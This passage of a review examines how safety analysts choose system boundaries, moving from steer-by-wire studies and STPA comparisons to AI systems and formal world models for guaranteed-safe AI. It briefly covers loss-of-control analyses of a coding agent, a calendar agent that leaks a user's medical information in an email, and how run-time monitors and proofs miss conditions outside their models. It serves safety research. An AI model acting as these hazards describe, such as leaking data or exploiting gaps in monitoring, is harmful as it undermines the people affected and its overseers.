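The steering research also includes cases where limiting the scope clearly changed the results. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues compared steer-by-wire with electric power steering, in which a motor assists the driver but a column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. They listed six hazards for steer-by-wire and four for power steering, with three hazards on both lists.

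Complete loss of steering is on the steer-by-wire list but not the power steering list. A broken mechanical linkage in a car with power steering could also leave the driver unable to steer, but the team left this out because ISO 26262 covers only electrical and electronic systems. A reader who didn't know this could conclude from the two lists that a driver can lose all steering only in a steer-by-wire car.

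The steer-by-wire HAZOP has a similar gap. The analysts listed 11 malfunctions of two functions, one that limits the effects of faults and one that warns the driver about them. The results table shows no hazards from these malfunctions because the analysts had excluded both functions from the hazard analysis, since their purpose is to reduce the harm from other malfunctions. But a driver who received no warning might keep driving with a fault that would have been harmless if the car had stopped.

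How the analysts treated the driver also affected the STPA results. The driver accounts for 7 of the 51 unsafe control actions in the steer-by-wire study and 21 of the 48 in the lane centering study, which many of the same researchers carried out. In the steer-by-wire study, they considered the driver's steering command technically outside the system, assumed a competent driver and did not examine why the driver might make a mistake. In the lane centering study, the driver was inside the item but also had more commands to give, so the boundary explains only part of the difference.

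### Comparisons of STPA with older methods

Most published comparisons test the methods rather than the boundary. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had three groups of seven students at the University of Stuttgart use STPA, fault trees and FMEA to analyse the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS.

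The researchers measured effectiveness by counting the different software safety requirements that students found with each method. STPA produced more than the other two methods, but it also took longer for people with little or no experience. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use. A method could score well on this measure by producing many minor or overlapping requirements. The students were also beginners, so the results may not apply to engineers with years of FMEA experience.

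This experiment comes fairly close to separating the effect of the method from the effect of the boundary. The researchers gave the students functional and design documents for each system, which defined much of what the system contained. The train door system, for example, consisted of a controller, an actuator, a sensor and the door. The students still had to set the scope of an FMEA or draw an STPA control structure, so the boundary was not completely fixed.

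Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. They applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, and concluded that the results were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system.

One likely reason is that their FMEA covered software defects, interface errors, timing problems and security as well as component failures. An FMEA limited to component failures would probably have found less. Sulaman was also the lead author of the earlier STPA study, so the FMEA may have benefited from what the researchers had already learned about the system.

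Leveson reports larger advantages for STPA in *An STPA Primer*:

- **Blood gas analyser:** a team spent a year on an FMEA of this medical device and found 75 hazardous scenarios, but not the one that later led to a recall. One person using STPA for two weeks found 175, nine of which led to the behaviour behind the recall.
- **Nuclear plant:** the Electric Power Research Institute had experts apply STPA, fault trees, FMEA and several other methods to the same plant design. Only STPA found a scenario for an accident that had really happened at a plant of that design.
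- **Japanese spacecraft:** STPA found everything in the fault tree analysis of an uncrewed cargo craft, as well as problems with its software and with interactions among the astronauts, the software and two groups of mission controllers.

The nuclear comparison is the most persuasive because the analysts did not know about the accident. Leveson does not say whether the person who analysed the blood gas device knew about the recall. Someone who did would have had a strong hint about where to look. Leveson also developed STPA, so she has a reason to emphasize its successes.

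Leveson says STPA also took much less time than the older methods, whereas Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found that it took longer. Both could be right, since an experienced analyst may work faster with STPA than a student who has just learned it. But the blood gas comparison was also between one person and a team, and the team may have spent part of its year on meetings and paperwork that the single analyst did not need.

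In some of these comparisons, the boundary may have changed along with the method. The spacecraft comparison is a likely example. An STPA control structure normally includes astronauts and mission controllers, while a fault tree includes them only if the analyst traces a fault back to them. If the original fault tree covered mainly equipment, some of STPA's extra findings came from adding people to the system. A fault tree team told to include the same people might have made some of those findings too.

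### Would another team draw the same boundary?

The best test of agreement would be to give several teams the same system and the same method, let each draw its own boundary, and compare their control structures and hazards. We can learn little about agreement from the comparisons above. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured the number of requirements, the time taken and how usable the students found each method, but not how far students using the same method agreed. In the nuclear comparison, separate experts analysed the same plant and disagreed about at least one serious scenario. But they used different methods, so the disagreement could have come from the methods, the experts or the boundaries they chose.

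The hazards identified for steer-by-wire with HAZOP and STPA matched well. This is encouraging because the two methods require different descriptions of the system, a list of functions for HAZOP and a control structure for STPA. But the same research team produced both descriptions from one scope, so they could have the same omission.

Becker and colleagues warn that their HAZOP list is not exhaustive and depends on the item definition, the interpretation of the guidewords and the analyst's judgement. A second team could therefore produce a different list even with the same boundary. In studies of human error in nuclear plants, separate teams also disagreed, although the studies compared their probability estimates rather than their boundaries.

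In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia modelled avionics problems using two kinds of fault tree. The number of correct solutions did not differ significantly between the two. The participants worked on problems that someone else had defined, so the experiment does not show whether they would have defined the problems in the same way.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the boundary. To do that, researchers could give two groups the same method, training, time and documents, and vary only what they tell each group to include in the system. One group might analyse a train door, while the other analyses the door, the platform and the train crew. The researchers would then count only hazards that could hurt a passenger boarding the train, because the second group would otherwise find more hazards just by having more to examine.

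The Fault Tree Handbook calculates the effect of omitting an event while changing only the boundary. Its probabilities are invented, so the calculation shows how large the effect can be, but not its usual size.

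## Where have analysts drawn the boundary around AI systems?

An AI model is the trained part of an AI system, such as the part of a chatbot that produces its text. An analyst could draw the boundary around the model alone, around the model and the software it operates, or around the company or public body that uses it. Analysts who apply STPA to AI have generally included more than the model, but they differ on how much more to include and whose losses to count.

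### Beyond the model

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for the wider boundary. Much AI safety research at the time focused on technical parts, such as the model's data and training objective. Dobbe's example is a model that predicts criminal activity. Engineers can measure bias in its predictions and try to correct it. But if officers already police some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and engineers may train the next model on data from those arrests. An analyst who looked only at the model would miss this loop, because part of it runs through the police. Dobbe would include both the setting the data come from and the setting in which officers use the model.

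Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to give up their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the model of the controlled process should have included how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health. Analysts could then have derived safety constraints, such as a requirement to give families a proper way to dispute the accusation.

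In 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, which concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk. Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, the people it affects and the organizations around it. Dobbe also objected that the experts listed risks without discussing how complete the list was or how they chose the risks.

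These examples show that a boundary around the model can be too narrow, but not how far to widen it. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) suggest a more practical limit. They applied STPA to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each, they drew three boundaries around processes such as collecting data, developing the model and using it. Developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them. Under STPA's designer-control rule, a boundary around the model alone would therefore enclose the part that developers are least able to change directly.

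For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found the boundary "use of the demo" too vague to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. They narrowed it to producing and sharing a specific output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, the artist writes the prompt, filters block some images, and somebody decides whether to publish. However, another use of the same generator may need its own analysis, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

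### The developer as the system

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, drew the boundary around an entire AI company. They studied a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with some independence, at work inside the company that developed it. The company is a generic one that they reconstructed from public documents. They list six losses from the point of view of its developers and executives:

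- intellectual property
- adherence to the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- legal and regulatory standing
- human control over the company's own infrastructure or code

Carlucci and colleagues leave death and injury off the company's list of losses. They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder that the company's outputs affect, and they count deaths and the loss of human control over critical infrastructure as losses to society. If someone stole a model, the company would lose intellectual property, while society might face the model's uncontrolled spread. Carlucci and colleagues concede that the company's perspective appears to understate the stakes, but argue that merging the two levels would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements".

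This follows Leveson's advice to assign each level the hazards it can control. A company can act on a hazard such as AI-written code entering its systems without an independent check, but it could do little with a hazard worded as "society loses control of AI".

However, the argument is stronger for keeping the system small than for keeping the list of losses short. In Leveson and Thomas's nuclear example, the boundary encloses only the plant, yet the loss is the death of people in a nearby city. Carlucci and colleagues could have listed deaths outside the company as a loss while keeping every hazard inside the company. Under their list, harm to outsiders counts only if the company also loses something, such as money or legal standing. Their own definition of loss of control is broader and includes "serious organisational or societal harms".

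They expect other analysts to disagree with some of their choices, because drawing boundaries, identifying losses and deciding what counts as a controller all take judgement. They therefore present their results as one defensible application of each method. The level of detail varies even within their paper. The STPA diagram has three controllers (safety and security staff, a software engineer and the coding agent), while a companion analysis of how such companies describe their governance has 15. Both use the same external boundary, but the limit of resolution is much finer in the second.

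### Background functions

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. A FRAM analyst describes a system as a set of functions, which are activities such as "develop software using an AI agent". Each function has up to six aspects: input, output, precondition, resource, control and time. Two functions are coupled when the output of one provides an aspect of the other, such as its input or a resource. The analyst then looks for ways that ordinary variation in several functions could combine to cause harm, even if nothing fails.

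As Carlucci and colleagues explain the method, foreground functions are the activities whose variation the analyst studies. Background functions are conditions the analyst assumes will stay stable over the period studied, and they mark the edge of the model. The coding agent model has four foreground functions, including generating code and adding it to the company's codebase. One of its two background functions provides computing infrastructure, and the other sets policies and permissions. Both have only outputs, so nothing else in the model can change them.

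The edge of a FRAM model therefore depends on the length of time it covers. Permissions may well stay the same during one coding task, but over several months staff could loosen them through a series of exceptions that each seem reasonable. To study this drift, Carlucci and colleagues move the policy function into the foreground, but they specify only its outputs and describe in the text the pressures that change the policies. The model shows that the policies affect all four foreground functions but leaves out the influences on the policies themselves.

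A background function is like the power supply in the US Department of Energy's FMEA guide, which the analyst assumes is always available. But a FRAM analyst draws the function and lists what it provides, so a reviewer can ask whether it will stay stable for long enough. This safeguard covers only conditions shown in the diagram.

### Smaller systems

Some analysts have drawn the boundary around a single use of AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, give the example of an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. Under the heading "System Boundaries", they describe the roles of the AI agent, the intelligence officers who receive its flags, and the people who check and adjust the agent, but they don't state exactly where the system ends. The messaging company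 supplies access to the chats, and the agent can also consult the internet, news feeds and other intelligence.

They list one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat. Their list of losses leaves out harms to the people whose messages the agency reads, such as a loss of privacy or a raid after a false alarm. One row of a later table mentions people affected by false alarms, and the system's goals include keeping false alarms within set limits. Privacy appears only as a possible cause of the hazard, in a scenario where the agent values it so highly that it fails to flag a threat.

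Barrett and colleagues limit their analysis to a simple control loop in operation. They leave systems with several AI agents, or with no single controller, for later work. They do not address alignment (whether an AI system's goals match what people intend) or whether anyone should build more capable systems.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied an even smaller system, an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacks the system, and each tool does what the agent tells it.

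Doshi and colleagues count the user as a direct stakeholder and the other people at the meeting as indirect ones. They turn what each group values into losses, such as a leak of private information for the user and late news of a change for the others. From these they derive two rules:

- An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
- After changing an event, the agent must immediately email everyone attending it.

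They propose that software outside the agent enforce such rules before each tool call. In a formal model of the system, an automated checker searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and found no violations with them in force. The result depends on the data being labeled correctly, since private information marked as public could still get through. Neither rule would stop the agent from moving a high-priority meeting or deleting a critical event, although Doshi and colleagues name both as risks.

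They deliberately leave out general-purpose agents because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a system with such a wide scope. This is a sensible way to get a result, but it leaves their method least developed for the agents that can do the most.

### Letting other people map the system

The people who draw the diagram also influence what is in it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. The researchers drew a first map of the system, mainly from the city's public register of the algorithms it uses, and asked people from outside the project to correct it.

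Eight people took part in the study: four from the city's staff, two from a municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organizations. Six of them marked up the map, and each group added different things:

- **City staff** added the political bodies above the system, from the aldermen who commissioned it to the national parliament.
- **Civil society staff** added ways to complain, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had taken part in the risk assessments and who held the software contractor accountable.
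- **Ombudsman staff** added organizations and counsellors that citizens could turn to for help. They added the least, and one remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

De Troya and colleagues combined the maps and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves. The part they published has three losses: denial of benefits, worsening system performance, and being unable to contest a decision. They say they could not have seen the potential hazards from the register alone. Only one or two people from each organization marked up the map, so the study gives no evidence of what another group would have added. The software's developers were not included because the study's main subject was the register. The study also included no citizens who had applied for welfare and no caseworkers who use the software, since the four city employees worked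 on algorithm governance or managed the product.

### Harms with no place in the analysis

The table compares five of these analyses. The last column gives examples of harms that have no loss of their own in the analysis.

| Analysis | Inside | Outside | Losses considered | Harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlucci and colleagues, coding agent | The AI company, its staff, agent and code | Customers and the public | Six losses to the company | Deaths outside the company |
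| Barrett and colleagues, chat monitoring | AI agent, officers and overseers | Suspects and the messaging company | A bomb in a crowded area | Suspects' loss of privacy |
| Doshi and colleagues, calendar agent | Agent, three tools and checks on their use | Other people at the meeting | Leaked information, late notice | A deleted critical event |
| De Troya and colleagues, welfare software | City, contractor, complaint routes and political bodies | Applicants' lives beyond the claim | Denied benefits, worse performance, no way to contest | Debt from benefits paid in error and reclaimed |
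| Rismani and colleagues, storyboards | Data collection, development, and making and sharing an image | Other uses of the generator | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation | Viewers deceived by a false image |

Most of these omissions come from the list of losses, so analysts could correct them without moving the boundary. Barrett and colleagues could add "an innocent person is arrested" to their losses and keep the same system. Rismani and colleagues already list the spread of false or harmful content as a hazard, but link it only to losses of quality and reputation.

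Analysts can also exclude harms by setting a minimum level of severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe, for the most capable AI systems. One framework it discusses covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That excludes the psychological harm a chatbot might cause by flattering its users. It also leaves unclear how to count small harms to many people. If a chatbot cost each of 50 million people $100, the total would be $5 billion, but each person's loss would be far below the threshold.

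Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide which hazards count. They also criticize safety cases that begin when a system is ready for release, because engineers make an aircraft safe through design decisions, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Their own example covers both development and use, but its main claim is limited to "catastrophic impact".

Analysts usually leave the software they use outside the boundary too. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft about 250 scenarios for their STPA, and they warn that such help can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool of this kind and includes the language model, the automated checks on its work and the engineer on call in the system. The hazards include a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that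 steers the analysis. An analyst who examined only the aircraft or medical device under study would have missed both hazards.

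## Which boundary rules carry over to a world model used in a safety proof?

Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of whatever the system might affect, and it cannot cover anything left out of that description. Whoever writes the description must therefore decide what to include, much as an analyst does at the start of a hazard analysis.

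Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's terms.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that proves that the AI system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

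For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the rest of the car, the road, the weather and other road users. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules.

### What the world model must contain

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover all future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. They also say the model need not be "complete", because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system.

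These statements are compatible, because a modeller can leave out a cause and still include its effects. For example, an overhead power line can carry less power on a hot, still day because it loses heat more slowly. A grid model without weather can still support a valid proof if it lets each line's limit fall as low as the worst weather could push it. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen in the real grid, along with some things that cannot. A proof that covers everything the model allows therefore also covers the real grid.

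The definition describes a good world model but doesn't explain how to find one. To lower the line's limit far enough, someone must already know that heat matters. Dalrymple and colleagues mention safety engineering as a related field and fault trees as one of its techniques, but they don't use the field's rules for placing boundaries.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and at level 3 human experts have audited all of it. The scale mainly measures how far people can trust what is in the model. For example, experts could audit every equation in a model of a chemical reactor and still not notice that it leaves out the drain to the river.

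In AI research, "world model" also means a model that learns from data to predict what will follow an action. Robots and game-playing programs use these models for planning. Some keep only the information that helps with the task, so *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes a model that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Suppose a delivery robot's model treats an empty corridor and a corridor with a person behind a door as the same state, because deliveries usually take equally long in both. The robot may deliver quickly, but nobody could use its model to write a rule about hitting people.

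A learned simulator could serve as the world model in a safety proof, but only at level 1. More trustworthy models are hard to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says they "remain challenging to construct".

### From engineering rules to conditions of a proof

The table shows what five engineering rules could become in a safety proof. Steps marked "Extrapolation" follow from the logic of the engineering rule, but Dalrymple and colleagues do not take them.

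| Engineering rule | Equivalent in a safety proof | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the losses first (STPA) | The specification decides which effects the model needs | Stated, but listing losses in plain words first is an extrapolation |
| State the hazard at the boundary and assume the worst environment (STPA) | Prove the specification for every permitted environment | The proof is stated, the placing of the hazard is an extrapolation |
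| List interfaces and assumptions (ISO 26262) | List the premises on which the proof depends | Partly stated |
| Name the background conditions that must stay stable (FRAM) | Check those conditions while the AI system runs | Run-time checks are stated, the link to FRAM is an extrapolation |
| Leave out rare or minor events (nuclear screening) | Add an upper limit for each omission to the proof's own limit | Extrapolation |

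**Losses.** In guaranteed safe AI, the specification plays much the same role as the list of losses in STPA, because an effect belongs in the world model only if it is relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

People write the specification in the world model's terms, so it can only cover losses that the model can represent. If a grid model contains only power flows, for example, the specification can't include a requirement about hospital patients. A team that built the model first might never notice that harm to patients was missing. The team could avoid this by listing losses in ordinary language before building the model, then checking that each loss has a counterpart in the model or a recorded reason for its absence.

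STPA's advice to draw the system boundary around what designers can control applies better to the specification than to the world model. The model has to cover the AI system's effects on everything the specification mentions, including things no designer controls. But the specification should require only outcomes that the AI system and its safeguards can bring about. If a storm can black out a town whatever the AI does, no verifier can prove that the town will never lose power.

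The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on such proofs through a programme directed by Ammann. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 research plan for the programme, offers one way to handle this. A specification could limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing, so the storm would no longer count against the AI. But if an AI already runs the grid, doing nothing might itself cause a blackout, and an AI that did no better would still pass.

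### Proving safety in the worst environment

If every route to a loss passes through a hazard, as in STPA, the loss cannot be more probable than the hazard:

P(loss) ≤ P(hazard)

Suppose a proof shows that an AI system running a chemical plant causes a toxic release with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ per year. The probability that such a release kills anyone is then also at most 10⁻⁶ per year, regardless of the wind or where people live, so the modeller can leave both out. This could save a lot of work, since towns are much harder to model than pipes. It works only for losses caused by the stated hazard. If the AI could also contaminate the plant's product, the specification would need a second hazard to cover harm to customers.

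When the environment can also help cause a hazard, the modeller has to represent it. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions for what happens next. The distributions represent uncertainty with known odds, such as the failure rate of a familiar valve. The set represents uncertainty that nobody can put odds on, and the verifier has to check every distribution in the set. One model can therefore treat some conditions as a probabilistic risk assessment would and others as STPA would.

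Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the modeller list a set of possible human behaviours, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would probably be too complicated to inspect. The verifier then checks the specification against every behaviour in the set. For the driver of a partly automated car, the set could include taking over after one second, after ten seconds and not at all.

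STPA's worst-case assumption leaves the analyst to think of causes such as a wet runway, but a safety proof that uses a world model can find causes the analyst missed. If the model has a variable for tire grip and lets it take any value from dry concrete to ice, the verifier will cover the wet runway even if nobody thought of it, though somebody still has to think of including grip.

The set can also be too large to be useful. If other drivers may do anything, including swerving into the car at any moment, nobody can prove that any car is safe. The modeller has to rule out some behaviour, and each exclusion becomes an assumption.

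### Assumptions as premises

The assumptions that engineers would list in an ISO 26262 item definition become premises in a proof. For example, a proof could show that the AI's settings will not overload a power line if demand stays within a stated range and the line limits are correct.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because each component's guarantee holds as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper on the subject, and Dalrymple and colleagues discuss methods for working out such contracts between the components of an AI system. The contracts let separate teams combine their proofs. If the grid team assumes that a generator reaches a new setting within five minutes, the generator team can try to prove that it does. If the generator team can only guarantee ten minutes, both teams will see the mismatch before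 the grid depends on the generator.

Ammann also points out that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. An item definition could help here too, because it records which elements, operating modes and interfaces the proof covers.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) applies the idea of a contract to models that an AI system learns. A warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The robot has rarely been there, so its model does not include the forklifts that use the shortcut. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified. The boundary of the proof would then follow the limits of the robot's experience and expand as the robot collected more data.

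### Premises that stop being true

The premises of a proof, like the background functions in a FRAM analysis, are assumed to stay stable, but any of them could become false after verification. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs. In their self-driving example, monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions the world model assumes, and a backup system takes over if it is not.

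The backup needs its own proof with weaker assumptions, because it operates when the main system's assumptions have failed. But its specification can be shorter. The main system might have to drive lawfully to a destination on roads with clear lane markings, while the backup only has to stop the car safely on almost any road. The team therefore has to draw a separate boundary for each system, and the backup's must allow for a wider range of conditions.

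Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest putting a time limit on each proof. When it expires, the AI system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This resembles the mission time in a reactor model, with the advantage that somebody has to recheck the assumptions at the end. The limit also gives the verifier fewer steps to check.

In their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a world model that represents uncertainty and for checks during operation. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) therefore goes too far when it objects that the approach has no mechanism to account for the limits of what the model captures. But these measures can still miss some of those limits, because a modeller can only represent doubts that somebody has had, and a monitor can only detect a change that affects something it measures.

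### A power grid

Suppose an AI system proposes new generator settings for a regional power grid every five minutes. A checker releases a proposal only if it can prove the result is safe. Otherwise, it refers the proposal to a human operator.

The team first lists two losses: injury or death from a power cut, and serious damage to equipment. It then draws the boundary at the substations where the grid delivers power to customers. The AI, checker, generators, lines and substations are inside. Customers, the weather, fuel suppliers and the neighbouring grid are outside. The hazards are an overloaded line, a generator pushed beyond its limits, a substation with the wrong voltage and a substation with no supply. The team assumes that a hospital's emergency generator fails, so it doesn't need to model the hospital.

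Next, the team lists the interfaces and what the proof assumes about each. The figures are invented.

| Interface | Assumption in the proof | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' demand | Each substation draws 60–100% of its nominal load | Meters |
| Effect of weather on lines | Each line can carry at least 80% of its rated power | Temperature sensors |
| Exchange with the neighbouring grid | Within 50 MW of the schedule | Meter at the border |
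| Reports of which lines are in service | Correct and less than a minute old | Comparison with measured flows |
| Commands to generators | Each generator reaches its new setting within five minutes | Comparison of output with setting |
| Fuel | Each generator has enough for the next hour | Gauges |

The team can now write the specification. Let *u* be the proposed settings and *E* the set of all environments that the table permits. Let *x(u, e)* be the state of the grid under those settings in environment *e*, and let *S* be the set of states that contain none of the four hazards. The checker releases *u* only if:

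*x(u, e)* is in *S* for every *e* in *E*

Researchers have already built parts of such a system. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to calculate grid settings from demand. Their test grids had 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They then used a verifier to bound the worst violation of the voltage, line and generator limits for every combination of loads from 60% to 100% of nominal.

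On the smallest grid, one ordinary neural network overloaded no lines in 5,000 test cases, but the verifier could not rule out large overloads elsewhere in the range. Giraud and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty for its worst possible violations, and the verifier then proved it would never overload a line in that range. On the larger grids, the verifier still could not rule out some overloads.

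Narrowing the permitted environments, by reducing the range of loads from both ends, lowered the limits on the violations, in many cases almost to zero. But at the narrowest setting, the two ends met at 80%, so the proof covered only one pattern of demand. A team can improve its result by permitting fewer environments, so readers need to see the list of permitted environments to judge the result.

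The proof also covers each moment separately. Giraud and colleagues leave for future work the limits on how fast a generator can change its output. Two successive settings could each be safe even if no generator could move from one to the other in time, so the table needs a row for commands to generators.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests what happens when a premise of its safety proof is false. A checker simulates each proposed action on a model of a 14-bus grid and blocks any that would break a limit. Rafy proves that no released action can lead to an unsafe state if every command passes through the checker and the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. In 500 trials where the model matched the simulated grid, the checker released none of the 421 unsafe proposals.

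Rafy then made the simulated grid differ from the checker's model, without moving the boundary or changing the checker. When demand at each bus differed by up to 20%, the checker accepted 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%.

Under the worst-case rule, the checker would test each action against 80% of every line's rating, so any action it released would respect the actual line limits even if they were 20% lower than expected. However, operators could never plan to send more than 80 MW through a line rated at 100 MW, so the checker would reject some settings that were safe and perhaps cheaper. Rafy's model also covers only the flow of real power and the layout of the network. It can represent a rule about overloaded lines but not one about voltage, so a team with the specification above would need a more detailed model.

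### Adding up what the proof leaves out

A team could leave rare or minor events out of a safety proof, as nuclear analysts do, if it added an upper limit for each omission to the final figure. Let V be a violation of the specification during a year, and let O be the event that an omitted pathway or a failed assumption comes into play. Then:

P(V) ≤ P(V without O) + P(O)

The proof limits the first term, and the team has to estimate the second from other evidence. It can simply add the omissions together, because the sum is an upper limit whether or not they are independent. For the grid, with invented figures:

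| Omitted pathway | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|
| A line's capacity falls below 80% of its rating | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A report of which lines are in service is wrong | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A generator responds too slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| **Total** | **10⁻⁴** |

If the proof limits violations within the model to 10⁻⁶ per year, the total limit is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. If the team spends another year tightening the proof to 10⁻⁹, the total falls to about 1.00001 × 10⁻⁴, an improvement of about 1%. Halving the chance of a wrong report about the lines would have reduced the total by about 15%. As with the redundant equipment in the Fault Tree Handbook, improving what is inside the boundary soon has little effect on the total.

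The total is an upper limit only if the table includes every omitted pathway and each figure is an upper limit rather than a best guess. The figures must also hold for the settings the AI chooses, which may be unusual.

Small errors in the model can accumulate as well. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

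(1 − ε)ⁿ

An AI that proposes settings every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. With ε at one in a million, the formula gives about 0.90, which leaves up to a 10% chance of a violation during the year. Reducing that to 10⁻⁴ would require an ε of about 10⁻⁹. The real risk may be much lower, since many wrong predictions would do no harm, but the proof would not show that.

The no-significant-change rule for nuclear waste repositories suggests a practical test, in which the team adds a doubtful factor to a trial version of the model and sees how much the result changes. Rafy's experiment works roughly this way. The share of unsafe actions that got through was more than five times as large with a 20% error in the line ratings as with demand errors of up to 20%, so a team with little time should deal with the ratings first.

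The nuclear thresholds themselves do not carry over, because a limit of 10⁻⁶ per year for core damage reflects what regulators accept from reactors. An AI team would have to start from the risk its own specification permits and reserve part of it for what the world model omits.

### How Safeguarded AI has chosen its scope

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, aims to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, now directs it. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described a "gatekeeper" that would contain a formal world model and safety specifications for one application domain, such as energy or transport. Each application would therefore have its own model and boundary, and nobody would have to model the whole world.

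According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding for the applications part of the programme. Two of the programme's projects show different ways of settling what to model:

- **Electricity:** the project in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. One of its aims is a series of test problems of varying scale and complexity, which would let researchers widen the model in stages.
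- **Medicines:** as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. Interviews are a sensible way to learn about causes that a modeller would not think of, though the people interviewed may share the same blind spots.

ARIA has since narrowed the programme. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). It later dropped a second call for applications that combine software with physical processes, and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for secure software, so the decision is weak evidence about whether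 world models of physical systems are feasible.

The boundary is easier to draw in cybersecurity because a program's code is already precise enough for a verifier to work on, but omitted pathways still matter. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out.

Ammann plans to extend the proofs in stages, from software alone to software and its hardware, and later to systems that depend on physical processes, such as power grids and medical devices. The research plan contains no test for whether a model includes enough. According to the plan, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over finding proofs. The programme is therefore also funding tools to help people audit these, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions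 and unusual cases.

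## Where does the engineering guidance fail for capable AI systems?

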